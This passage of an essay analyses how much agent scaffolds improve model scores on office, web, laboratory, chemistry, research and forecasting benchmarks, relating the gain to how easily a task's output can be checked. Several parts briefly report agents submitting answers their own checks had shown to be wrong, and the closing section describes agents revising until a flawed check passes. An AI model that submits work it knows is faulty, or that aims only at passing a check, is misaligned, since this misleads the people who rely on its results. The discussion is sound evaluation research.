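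A more useful experiment would test two versions of the scaffold with the same model, tools and token budget, changing only the feedback on progress. The evaluators would choose a few milestones in each exercise in advance. One version would tell the agent when it reached a milestone, and the other would record the milestone without telling the agent. The difference in captured flags would measure how much the feedback helped, and the records from the second version would show how far the agent got without feedback before it failed.

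## Office work, data analysis and web research, where only parts can be checked

Suppose a retailer asks an agent for a memo on whether to close its weakest shop, and provides a folder with the accounts, the lease and the staff list. The agent reports that the shop lost €240,000 last year, that the lease runs until March 2028, that closing would affect 12 employees and that most customers would move to the company's other shop. It recommends closing. The agent can check the first three claims against the accounts, the lease and the staff list. But nothing in the folder shows where the customers would go, and two managers with the same facts could disagree about the recommendation.

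No single test checks the whole memo, but three of its five main claims have a quick and fairly reliable run-time check. Much office work, data analysis and web research is like this, so the prediction depends on whether we rate the whole task or its parts. The memo as a whole looks hard to check, which suggests a small scaffold gain, but most of the statements in it look easy to check, which suggests a larger one.

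### Checking one claim at a time

Like an essay, a memo is easier to check when each statement comes with its evidence. If it names the file and shows the sum behind the €240,000, a checker only has to repeat one calculation. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) makes a similar point about OfficeQA Pro, a benchmark in which a model must find the right US Treasury records before it calculates anything. An analyst's work should include the sources and intermediate steps as well as the answer, so that a reviewer can check it.

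The checker's job should also be narrow. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's report on a model for professional work, argues that if a checker solves the whole problem again, it may just add a new chain of errors. In Apodex's scaffold, a checker gets one claim, the evidence for it and the requirement the claim has to meet, and tries to refute the claim. A failed check identifies the statement at fault, so the main agent can fix only that statement.

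This approach can miss what a document leaves out. If the lease contains a large penalty for leaving early and the memo never mentions it, every claim in the memo may still pass. To catch the omission, a checker has to compare the memo with the request and read files that the memo doesn't cite.

### How VeriHarness works

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarness*, describe a scaffold that looks for both wrong claims and omissions, without access to reference answers or grading rubrics. The same model does the work and checks it, so any improvement can't come from a stronger checker. The procedure has five steps:

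1. The model attempts the task ten times in the benchmark's own scaffold.
2. A *resolver* finds claims on which the attempts differ. For each one, it looks for the check that best separates the competing versions, such as opening the source file or redoing a sum.
3. A *challenger*, which can't see the resolver's work, takes the claims that all ten attempts share. It thinks of ways each could be wrong and tests them, and it looks for requirements that every attempt missed.
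4. A fresh copy of the model reads both sets of findings, picks the attempt with the fewest proven defects and lists the corrections that the evidence supports.
5. The model makes those corrections and records any claim that the evidence didn't settle.

In the paper's example, a task asks for a company's 2025 revenue from its final report. Two attempts take 100 million from a draft, one takes 120 million from the final report, and all three label the figure as dollars. A majority vote would choose 100 million dollars. The resolver determines from the version history that the final report replaced the draft, and the challenger finds from the source's metadata that the currency is euros. None of the attempts contains the corrected answer, 120 million euros.

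The resolver and challenger also have 18 short instruction files, called skills, which people wrote for different kinds of document. Some explain how to read a workbook's formulas or a document's tracked changes, and others list common mistakes.

### Two models on five benchmarks

The team tested Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 on five benchmarks of long tasks. The table compares the average single attempt with the full procedure, which includes corrections. Each benchmark has its own scoring scale.

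| Benchmark | Tasks | Grader | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 480 in banking, law and consulting | Expert-written rubric, applied by a model | 48.1 → 54.8 (+6.7) | 35.8 → 47.5 (+11.7) |
| Workspace-Bench Lite | 100 in folders with many linked files | Rubric, applied by a model | 56.5 → 65.4 (+8.9) | 60.5 → 67.3 (+6.8) |
| WorkBuddy Bench | 200 in code, office files and web pages | Tests, rules and model judges | 73.2 → 78.2 (+5.0) | 79.0 → 83.7 (+4.7) |
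| SpreadsheetBench 2 | Business workbooks | Recalculation and comparison with a reference | 27.3 → 32.2 (+4.9) | 30.1 → 34.3 (+4.2) |
| JobBench | 65 from 35 white-collar occupations | Rubric, applied by a model | 30.9 → 36.2 (+5.3) | 42.8 → 47.6 (+4.8) |
| Average | | | 47.2 → 53.4 (+6.2) | 49.6 → 56.1 (+6.4) |

The single attempts already ran in scaffolds with tools, so these gains are in addition to whatever those scaffolds added to the bare model.

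The team also scored a version that picks one of the ten attempts and leaves it unchanged, to measure how well the check works for selection alone. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, this version raised the score from 47.2 to 51.6. The selection oracle scored 62.7, so the check captured 28% of the headroom.

| Way of choosing among ten attempts | Flash, average score | Share captured | Opus, average score | Share captured |
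|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 47.2 | 0% | 49.6 | 0% |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 2% | 50.4 | 6% |
| Model with access to the files, no set procedure | 49.4 | 14% | 51.6 | 15% |
| VeriHarness, selection only | 51.6 | 28% | 53.7 | 30% |
| Selection oracle | 62.7 | 100% | 63.1 | 100% |

In office work, selecting answers by voting achieved almost nothing. Giving the model access to the files captured about 15% of the gain a perfect check would give, and adding the procedure and skills roughly doubled that, to less than a third. In formal proof, Lean's check captures all of the gain. This contrast supports the claim that ease of checking predicts how much a scaffold adds.

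The five benchmarks fit the claim less neatly. The share captured is 42% for Flash and 35% for Opus on SpreadsheetBench 2, and only 13% and 19% on JobBench. These two benchmarks match the claim, since an agent can recalculate a workbook but has no such check for most of JobBench's mixed documents. However, on Workspace-Bench Lite, which a model grades with a rubric, the share is 40% and 38%, about the same as on the spreadsheets. Grader noise also lowers the measured share, because the oracle picks the attempt with the highest grade, which may be one the judge happened to mark generously.

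The gains over a single attempt required a much larger budget. The roughly 26,000 attempts cost over $100,000, or about $40 for each set of ten. Selection then cost $1.44 per task with Flash and $3.92 with Opus, and correction cost about three times as much as selection. Given the same ten attempts, the full procedure beat majority voting by 5.9 points with Flash and 5.7 with Opus. A model that could read the files, pick an attempt and correct it in its own way averaged 50.7 with Flash and 53.1 with Opus, and VeriHarness's procedure and skills added about 3 points beyond that.

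In some cases the grader and the checker were the same model. Opus graded Workspace-Bench Lite, and Flash graded the office tasks in WorkBuddy Bench, so part of those gains could come from a model giving higher scores to corrections like its own. *JobBench* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with a stronger model to within 0.7%, but two models can agree and both differ from an expert. SpreadsheetBench 2 uses a program to compare cells, which avoids this problem, and both models gained more than 4 points on it.

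### When every attempt makes the same mistake

Voting relies on attempts making different mistakes. Zhang, Han and colleagues tested this on Opus's attempts at APEX-Agents, whose rubrics allow each claim to be graded separately. All ten attempts agreed on 917 of 1,692 claims, but 34% of the agreed values were wrong. Some of these errors were claims that all ten attempts left out, which the team counted as agreement. On the 775 disputed claims, at least one attempt was right 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time.

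All ten attempts agreed on a wrong value for about 310 claims, or 18% of the total. If mistakes were independent and each attempt were right 66% of the time, all ten would be wrong on about one claim in 50,000. The attempts came from one model reading the same files, so a misleading label or an easily overlooked footnote could cause the same error in all of them.

By these figures, voting would be right on about 57% of the claims if it took the most common value for each one, and selection would be right on about 70% if a perfect check chose among the existing values for each claim. For the other 30%, no attempt had the right value, so the agent would have to find it in the files, which is what the correction step is for.

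Even a reliable check can add little through selection when all the attempts give the same answer. On 154 APEX-Agents tasks where all ten attempts agreed, choosing one gained only 0.6 points over the average attempt. On 262 tasks where the answers differed, it gained 6.1 points.

The challenger is meant to catch shared errors, but it misses many of them. With Opus, the challenger alone raised the five-benchmark average from 49.6 to 52.6, while the resolver alone raised it to 54.3. The challenger never rejected a claim that all ten attempts had right. In about 70% of the errors it missed, it had checked an earlier result that was correct, and the mistake came in a later step. For example, it might confirm a company's total costs but not notice that the profit margin uses revenue from the wrong year.

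Knowing where to look therefore matters as much as being able to look. Without the 18 skills, Opus's average fell from 56.1 to 53.8, and its APEX-Agents score fell from 47.5 to 42.0. The team also started with an empty library and let the model write its own skills from failures on development tasks. On tasks it hadn't learned from, the model scored 11.0 points higher with the new library than with an empty one on APEX-Agents, and 5.7 points higher on SpreadsheetBench 2. One of the learned rules is that a recalculation that matches the ten attempts doesn't prove them right, since it may repeat their mistake.

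### The largest gain, on work that experts grade

Opus's 11.7-point gain on APEX-Agents is the result that fits the checkability claim least well, if we rate whole fields by how easy they are to check. APEX-Agents covers banking, law and consulting, where people usually expect to need an expert's opinion, and experts wrote its rubrics. Yet the gain is more than twice the 4.2 points on SpreadsheetBench 2, where a program can recalculate every formula, and the 4.7 points on WorkBuddy Bench, which includes code with tests.

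The rubrics, however, suggest that checkability belongs to the parts of a task, and that APEX-Agents contains many checkable parts. Its 434 tasks have 1,692 graded claims, an average of about four per task, and each claim names one quantity or one conclusion. An expert had to decide the right figure and which clause governed the case, but an agent with the files can often trace the figure or read the clause.

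That explanation could fit almost any result. After a large gain, someone can usually find a checkable part of the task, and after a small one they can point to the parts that need judgement. To test it, raters would have to sort the rubric items before anyone sees the scores, separating those that can be checked against the files from those that need an opinion. If the explanation is right, the checker's corrections will mostly improve scores on the first group. The published averages don't separate the two groups, but the team has released its code and the graded attempts, so other researchers could run this test.

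Some of Opus's 11.7-point gain on APEX-Agents has little to do with the type of task. Opus started at 35.8, which left more room to improve than on most of the other sets, and its attempts often disagreed with one another. The scoring also differs, since APEX-Agents counts the share of tasks that succeed, while JobBench and Workspace-Bench Lite average the rubric points. Correcting the last wrong figure in an answer may therefore turn a failed task into a success on APEX-Agents but add only a fraction of a task's score on the other two. Flash gained 6.7 points on the same tasks, so the gain also depends on the model. Measured by the share of errors removed, Opus gained more on WorkBuddy Bench (22%) than on APEX-Agents (18%).

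Part of the gain may come from skills tailored to tasks in the benchmark. People wrote the skills partly in response to failures on development tasks, and the full-benchmark scores may include some of those tasks. But learned skills also improved results on held-out tasks, which suggests that this overlap doesn't explain the whole gain.

Evaluators should look at a task's rubric as well as its field. A legal task of identifying which of two contracts sets the notice period is easier to check than a programming task graded on whether the design is readable.

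### Two scaffolds on GDPval and other professional work

GDPval is OpenAI's set of realistic office tasks, whose outputs include documents, slides and spreadsheets. *DAYJOB* (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark of this kind, describes GDPval as 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. The expert graders rated 89% of the public 220-task subset as well specified. On the rest, an agent could have trouble checking its work because the request is unclear.

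The Apodex report compares the same model in two scaffolds on GDPval and three related benchmarks. One is a simple ReAct loop. In the other, a lead agent divides the work among copies of the model, sends out checkers of the kind described earlier and combines the results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | ReAct | Agent team | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Office work, judged by comparison | 69.5 | 78.8 | +9.3 | 30% |
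| FrontierFinance | Investment research, graded by rubric | 48.7 | 54.3 | +5.6 | 11% |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, law and consulting | 34.4 | 38.5 | +4.1 | 6% |
| DeepSearchQA | Finding and combining facts from the web | 88.2 | 92.4 | +4.2 | 36% |

The largest gain in points is again on work that no program can grade, here GDPval. But GDPval scores are win rates and, like VisualBench's net preferences, can rise when a report is better written or presented, even if its facts are unchanged. The gain on DeepSearchQA is less than half as large in points, but the agent team removed a larger share of the errors there, and an agent can look up most of the facts.

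This is weak evidence about checking in particular. The agent team used more computation, and no result in the report separates the effect of the checkers from that of the extra workers or the shared plan. The developers also trained the model to work in such teams and ran the tests themselves. The results vary with the model too. A smaller version of Apodex gained 10.2 points on FrontierFinance and 3.5 on APEX-Agents from the same change of scaffold.

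GDPval leaderboards can't fill this gap. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* runs every model in one scaffold, Stirrup, which has a command line and a web browser, and ranks the models by blind comparisons of their work. Using one scaffold makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how much any model gains from the scaffold or how much better it might do in another.

### Web tasks and the limits of looking things up

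An agent doing web research can check a statement by finding it in a second source. This takes a minute or two and works well for dates, names and published figures, but it fails when sources copy one another. If a news report misstates a city's population and ten other sites repeat the figure, the agent finds ten sites that agree on the wrong number, just as ten attempts at a task can share a mistake. The Apodex report recommends checking against an independent kind of source, such as a census table for a figure that came from the news.

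An agent acting on websites can also partly check its work, because it sees the page change. After placing an order, for example, it can look for it in the order history. A survey by Guo and colleagues collects published results for WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of shopping sites, forums and similar services, in which a program checks the final answer or the state of the site. GPT-4o scored 13.1% in the row the survey lists as model only, and between 19.2% and 54.6% in various scaffolds. Gemini 3 Pro scored between 51.2% and 71.6%, depending on the scaffold.

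These numbers come from different teams with different budgets, so they show only roughly what the scaffolds contributed. But all the scaffolds were tested on the same websites with the same grader, and any agent that acts on a site gets some response from it. The 20-point range for Gemini 3 Pro therefore suggests that things besides ease of checking matter, such as how the scaffold describes a page to the model or when it lets the model stop. Starace's 28-point gap on GAIA also came from running one model in different scaffolds.

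### Learning when to check

A scaffold with a check available still has to decide when to use it. Yi and Song (2026), in *HarnessMDP*, trained a controller to make that decision. At each step it chooses one of seven operations (observe, retrieve, call a tool, draft, check, revise or submit), and an unchanged language model carries it out. The controller learned from records of earlier runs. For each run, the training used the weight

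w = exp(A / β)

where A is the run's score minus the average score of all runs on the same task, and β sets how strongly the training favours better runs. The controller received no reward for checking as such. It learned to check only where runs that did so had scored well.

Yi and Song tested it on six task sets they built and on adapted versions of two public benchmarks, τ-bench retail (customer service) and DB-Bench (database questions). They also tested a scaffold that forces a check before every submission. The table gives score changes in points out of 100.

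| Tasks | Original scaffold | Learned controller | Forced check | Runs in which the learned controller checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 71.2 | +10.0 | 0.0 | 17.8% |
| Planning | 38.5 | +2.6 | −2.3 | 6.7% |
| Knowledge work | 45.0 | +1.4 | +0.1 | 5.6% |
| Research questions | 31.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 13.9% |
| Long memory | 45.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0% |
| Multiple tools | 52.8 | −1.3 | +0.3 | 8.9% |
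| Customer service (adapted) | 33.7 | +18.2 | +0.1 | 17.2% |
| Database questions (adapted) | 41.5 | +13.2 | −0.5 | 16.7% |

Among the six controlled sets, coding, which has unit tests, gains the most from a scaffold, while the others gain little or nothing. This fits the claim that scaffolds add more when a task is easy to check. The adapted benchmarks complicate this. An agent querying a database can see whether its query ran but not whether it answered the user's question, and a customer-service agent can't see the correct final state of the account. Both tasks gained more points than coding, though scaffolds removed a larger share of errors in coding (35%, against 27% and 23%).

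The coding result is less solid than it looks. Coding scores were already close to the maximum under the original scoring rules, and the 10-point gain appeared only after Yi and Song recalibrated the scorer. The recalibrated scorer gives credit for testing and checking as well as for properties of the code, so a controller that checks more often could score higher without writing better programs. The same scoring procedure also supplied both the training signal and the final score for every set of tasks.

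Forcing a check before every submission changed the score by no more than half a point in seven of the eight settings and lowered it in planning. In the research tasks, the learned controller checked in 13.9% of runs, up from none, but the share of runs submitted too early rose by 25 percentage points and the score stayed flat.

Each set has only 20 held-out tasks. Yi and Song ran each policy 180 times per set, but these were nine runs of the same 20 tasks, so the noise from having few tasks remains. If one task went from no marks to full marks in all nine runs, the set's score would rise by 5 points. The differences between planning, knowledge work and the three sets near zero are all smaller than that.

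## Laboratory work, physical trials and open-ended research, where checks are slow or a matter of judgement

A chemist may wait a day to learn that a reaction made almost no product, and the low yield alone doesn't identify the cause. Water in the solvent may have spoiled the catalyst, the temperature may have been too low, or the product may have washed away during purification. A compiler can point an agent to the faulty line of code, but an agent that planned this reaction learns only that something went wrong, so its next plan is closer to a guess than to a repair.

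Slow checks also leave few chances to try again, and the earlier retry example showed how much a limit of two attempts can hurt. Laboratory results are noisy, and repeating a measurement uses time that could have gone to another design. Suppose a laboratory has time for four measurements, 30% of proposed designs work, and one measurement passes 80% of working designs and 20% of faulty ones. If the agent tests up to four designs once each and takes the first that passes, it delivers a working design 54% of the time and a faulty one 31% of the time. If it tests up to two designs twice each and requires both measurements to pass, it delivers a working design 34% of the time and a faulty one 5% of the time.

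These limits apply to the gain from checking. A scaffold can also give a model papers, databases and software, which remain available even when experiments are slow. Scaffolds could therefore still add a lot in laboratory fields.

### Biology questions that need a search, a program or an experiment

LAB-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, tests practical biology research skills, such as reading papers and working with DNA sequences. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) ran recent models on more than 1,900 similar but harder tasks, with and without tools (mainly web search and code execution). How much the tools helped depended on what the question needed.

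| Kind of question | What the agent has to do | Result with tools |
|---|---|---|
| A fact in one paper, patent or clinical trial | Find the document and read it | Large gain |
| A DNA sequence supplied with the question | Edit or measure a long string exactly | Large gain, with smaller differences between models |
| A detail in a paper's supplementary files | Find the files and open many formats | Clear gain, but scores well below those for main text |
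| A figure in an unnamed paper | Find the paper, then read the right figure | Reading the figure remained a bottleneck |
| A record in a specialised database | Navigate the database and pick the right entry | Still among the lowest scores |

The sequence questions show that an agent can sometimes check laboratory work well at run time. One task is to design primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark which stretch a copying reaction will copy. The grader simulates the reaction, and an agent that can run code could write a similar simulation to test its primers before submitting. Database questions should also be easy to check once the agent opens the right record, but agents had trouble reaching it.

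*LABBench2* covers the models' own tools, while *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) tests a system that retrieves passages from the literature. It runs GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on the original LAB-Bench, each with and without those passages. The clearest gain was on sequence questions, where accuracy rose from 52.5% to 63.8%. The model declined to answer 15% of these questions without the passages and about 1% with them. Of the questions it answered, it got about 62% right without the passages and 65% with them, so about three quarters of the gain came from attempting more multiple-choice questions. On database questions, both models scored a point or two lower with the passages, a difference too small to mean much because the two conditions used slightly different sets of questions.

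Retrieval helped more with questions about single papers. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety evaluation of a coding model, a retrieval tool greatly raised scores on LAB-Bench's literature questions. But the evaluators had loaded the tool with every paper in the question set, which made the search much easier than searching the whole literature.

Published scores on data analysis are weak evidence of how much scaffolds add. BixBench tests agents with multi-step analysis questions about real biological data. *Speak to a Protein* (2025) reports that frontier models scored about 17% on the original open-answer questions, while the best system scored 88.7% on a revised set of 50 tasks. The difference doesn't isolate the effect of scaffolds, because the systems had changed and experts had rewritten or removed ambiguous questions and corrected wrong reference answers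 before the second result.

Scoring methods also differ. In BixBench's original multiple-choice procedure, a second model is given the agent's completed analysis and answer, then selects an option. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) gave the second model only the answer. *BioAgent Bench* (2026), which runs models on bioinformatics tasks in Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, does not compare the models directly because the scaffold heavily influences the results. That suggests scaffolds matter in this field, but without a common baseline the results don't show how much a scaffold adds.

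These benchmarks test what an agent can look up, calculate or infer from existing data. Even LABBench2's questions on faulty laboratory protocols have answers fixed in advance, because an expert inserted the error and wrote the question around it. Laurent and colleagues list laboratory execution among the parts of research their benchmark simplifies.

### Chemistry with software in place of the laboratory

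Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Crucible*, ran 14 models on 1,078 chemistry tasks, both with 75 specialised tools and without any tools. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.44 with tools and 0.19 without. Tools raised every model's score, by between 0.15 and 0.33. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.545 with tools and 0.239 without.

The 50 tasks that ask for experiments and the 20 that ask for simulation files are impossible without tools, but they contribute less than 3 points of GLM-5.3's 31-point gain. The gain is therefore large for a field that people associate with slow checks. But the tools are all software, and no agent had to wait for a physical experiment.

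Liu and colleagues report the comparison only for the benchmark as a whole, so it doesn't show which kinds of task gained most. The scores with tools are only indirect evidence. On molecular energies, which a program can calculate, the best model scored 0.81. On yield prediction, where the agent must estimate how much product a reaction gave, the best model only matched a rule that predicts the same number every time. The agent can't run the reaction, and none of its software can substitute for running it.

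For reactions with yields below 20%, only one of the models' 140 predictions came within 10 percentage points of the measured yield. For one of these reactions, GLM-5.3 raised the possibility that an additive might poison the catalyst, but dismissed it as speculative and predicted a yield of 80%. The measured yield was 0.5%.

The optimisation tasks supply the missing experiment from an archive. The agent chooses reaction conditions, and the tool returns the yield that chemists measured for them. Each request uses up part of a fixed budget. The score is

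(best yield the agent found − expected best from random choice) / (best yield possible − expected best from random choice)

A score of zero means the agent did no better than random choice with the same budget. Models averaged between 0.20 and 0.46, though random choice would average a little above zero because negative scores count as zero. The agents got an immediate result for every experiment but still found much less than was available in the archive.

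The choice of experiments was part of the problem. Many of these tasks used the Suzuki–Miyaura reaction, a standard way to join two carbon fragments. In most of them, triphenylphosphine had the highest average yield of any ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst). The three models with the best overall scores tended to start with two other ligands and rarely tested triphenylphosphine, so they often had no results to show how well it worked. Ling-3.0-Flash, which ranked twelfth overall, did best at optimisation.

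### How substitute checks mislead

A simulator or predictive model can turn a slow check into a quick one, but it answers a narrower question than the experiment would. Crucible uses four substitutes of this kind:

| Substitute | What it can confirm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator of a liquid-handling robot | The robot can carry out the steps with the given containers and volumes | Whether the reaction works |
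| Quantum-chemistry program | The energy under the settings the agent chose | Whether those settings suit the molecule |
| Model that predicts binding | The molecule is likely to bind to a protein | Whether it binds in reality |
| Archive of past measurements | The yield under conditions that chemists have tried | Conditions outside the archive |

The quantum-chemistry program can mislead an agent because it finishes normally even when the settings are wrong. In one task, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning calculated the energy barrier of a reaction involving a negatively charged molecule, but its settings left out mathematical terms needed to describe such a molecule. All six calculations completed, and the model submitted an incorrect barrier of −14.0 kcal/mol. All 14 models made errors on runs in which every calculation completed within budget.

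Predictions are more useful for deciding what to test than for replacing the test. Suppose 5% of an agent's proposed molecules bind to their target, and a predictor accepts 90% of those and 20% of the rest. About 19% of the accepted molecules will bind. That is almost four times the original rate, so the predictor saves a lot of laboratory work, but an agent that stops at the first accepted molecule would usually submit one that doesn't bind.

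Agents also ignored correct check results. When Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was identifying a molecule from its measurements, a tool showed that its preferred candidate had the wrong chemical formula. The model still ranked that candidate first and one with the right formula second. In seven design tasks, no molecule could meet all the requirements, so the right response was to submit nothing. The models submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts, sometimes after concluding that a requirement could not be met. In the retry formula, attempts that fail the check never reach the grader, but these agents submitted some of theirs.

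### People at the bench

The best evidence on AI assistance in a real laboratory comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through a series of laboratory tasks without guidance. Of these, 77 could use the internet and leading models, and 76 could use only the internet. Four people in the first group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the second (6.6%).

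With only nine successes, this comparison could easily miss a real effect. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), the success rate was 68.8% with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both some harm and more than a doubling.

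The trial measures how much models help people, not scaffold gain. Participants did what a scaffold does for a coding agent, deciding when to ask the model, carrying out its suggestions and reporting what happened. Hong and colleagues found that models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the tasks, and participants struggled to get accurate answers. Code execution helped greatly with sequence questions in LABBench2, so a better scaffold might have reduced those errors, but the trial can't show whether it would because no group used the same models in a different scaffold.

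Almost no studies compare the same model with and without a scaffold on tasks that end in a physical experiment. This doesn't mean that the gains are small, because such trials take a lot of time to run. One trial would have taken almost 24,000 hours of participants' time if every participant had attended all 39 four-hour sessions. A researcher can compare two scaffolds on a set of software tasks in days.

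### A model connected to a robotic laboratory

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory to run physical experiments aimed at reducing the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of ingredients instead of in living cells. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost*, good recipes are difficult to find without many experiments because the ingredients interact in ways that are hard to predict.

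GPT-5 designed a batch of recipes, and the robots mixed them, kept them warm and measured how strongly the product glowed. GPT-5 then analysed the results and designed the next batch. According to Blotnick's *Ginkgo Bioworks' Autonomous Laboratory Driven by OpenAI's GPT-5 Achieves 40% Improvement*, the system tested 36,000 conditions in six rounds. R&D World reports that this took six months and cut the cost of the test protein to $422 per gram. The companies' preprint, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports a 40% lower cost per gram and a 27% higher concentration of protein than the previous best result.

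The check was still slow, at about a month per round, but each round gave GPT-5 an average of 6,000 results to learn from. Such large batches suit a problem in which the laboratory can test thousands of recipes side by side, but would help much less with a synthesis in which each step needs the product of the one before. The test protein was also easy to measure because it fluoresces, so a light reading shows how much of it the mixture has produced. Other proteins may need a slower test.

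According to the preprint, the model and robots together designed the experiments, ran them, analysed the data and formed new hypotheses. Blotnick and R&D World both describe human involvement as minimal, which is not a measured number of hours. People had chosen the problem and built the laboratory.

The 40% figure compares the final recipe with earlier work by other teams, so it doesn't isolate what GPT-5 contributed. A simpler search method might also have found a better recipe with 36,000 experiments. A fair test would give another method the same laboratory and the same number of experiments, as Crucible does with its random-choice baseline. The project does show that builders can make a task easier to check, since the same recipe problem would rate much lower on the rating sheet in a laboratory where people mix each sample by hand.

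### Research projects that experts judge

In AI research, code runs or crashes within minutes, but whether the experiments answer the question is a matter of judgement. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' own authors to grade the results as conference submissions. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with any provider's models. Each had six days, $3,000 of model credits, computing power for experiments and web access.

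The agents did all the engineering without human help. The authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, and found that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

As instructed, the agents sent drafts to AI reviewers during the work, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision. The AI reviews raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. In the repair formula, this means the check caught many of the errors but the fix rate was low. Fixing a flaw in a study's design may require a new study, whereas a failed software test can often be fixed by changing one line.

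Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. Both finished with hours to spare and less than half of the model credits spent, so having too few attempts, which limits laboratory work, doesn't explain the failure either.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures. This makes it less likely that a fault in OpenClaw caused them, but the model and the scaffold changed together, so the comparison doesn't measure scaffold gain. The evidence comes from only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also already answered the questions in their own way, which could have made them harsher. A bare model could not have run any experiments, so the scaffold added something substantial, but a score for the finished paper hardly reflects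 it.

Blind peer review would remove some of these biases, but it is a noisy check. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice sent the same papers to two committees. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and publicise only the ones that get in.

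### Forecasting, where the outcome comes too late

An agent that estimates how likely a new law is to pass by December can't check its answer while it runs, because the outcome isn't known yet. If scaffolds helped only by letting agents check their answers, they would add nothing to this task.

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over all questions. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater and measures several of its parts separately. Three of the paper's four tests used ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events. The fourth used questions from prediction markets that were still open, so no search could reveal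 the answer.

| Addition | Questions | Brier score without it | Brier score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web and news search | ForecastBench | 0.1230 | 0.1140 |
| Web and news search | 64 live market questions | 0.3609 | 0.1002 |
| Average of ten forecasts instead of one | ForecastBench | 0.1182 | 0.1140 |
| Correction that moves cautious forecasts towards 0 or 1 | ForecastBench | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |

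Search helped by 7% on the ForecastBench set and by 72% on the live markets. The difference is likely due to the age of the questions. The ForecastBench set dates from July 2024, while the live markets were open in August 2025, when a model without search could be missing more than a year of news. Without search, the system did worse on the live markets than a forecaster who always said 50%. Search quality also matters, since the weakest search method in the study was barely better than no search.

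Averaging works without a check because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If two forecasts give an event 60% and 90% and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085, but the averaged forecast of 75% scores 0.0625. Asking a model to pick the best of ten forecasts scored 0.1191, worse than the plain average. A supervising model that found disagreements among the ten and searched for facts to settle them did better, at 0.1125. Part of a forecast can therefore be checked, as in office work, even though the whole forecast can't.

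An agent can forecast better with fewer searches. In a test in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), an agent that built a model of the question before searching for the facts it needed used 11.7 searches per question and scored 0.0802, where lower is better. An agent that searched first and then built its model used 23.9 searches and scored 0.0882.

Tournaments run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, provide less controlled evidence. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which collect news and use one standard prompt, against bots built by outside developers. In the second quarter of 2025, one of the simple bots came second, and Metaculus concluded that the model mattered more than the scaffold. After the autumn 2025 tournament, Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* concluded that scaffold choices make a much larger difference once everyone uses leading models.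 This fits Ge and colleagues' ratings, in which the strongest models differ less from one another than scaffolds do.

Spring 2026 was the first time no simple bot reached the top ten. Better scaffolds may explain this, but so may newer models, since the best simple bot used GPT-5.1 and some competitors used GPT-5.4. *What AI forecasting strategy works best?*, Metaculus' survey of developers in that tournament, compared 33 features of their bots with the bots' scores. Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had the strongest correlation with score, at 0.42. Features meant to improve research, such as reading web pages in full (0.33), had slightly more support than those meant to improve reasoning, such as having the model criticise its own forecast (−0.07). None of the 33 correlations was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and the sample of about 40 bots was too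 small to detect anything but a strong effect.

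## When the check itself is wrong or incomplete

An agent that revises until its check passes will stop at the first answer the check accepts, right or wrong. The agent that added currencies to the online shop could finish with code that passes every existing test but calculates refunds at the wrong exchange rate. More attempts make this more likely, because each one is another chance to produce a wrong answer that passes.

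In the retry model, the fraction of accepted answers that are right is pt / (pt + (1 − p)f), however many attempts the agent makes. The table uses the earlier example of a model that is right 30% of the time (p = 0.3), with a check that passes every right answer (t = 1) and a fifth of the wrong ones (f = 0.2).

| Attempts allowed | Check passes | Answer is right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 30% | 14 points |
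| 2 | 69% | 47% | 22 points |
| 5 | 94% | 64% | 30 points |
| 20 | 100% | 68% | 32 points |

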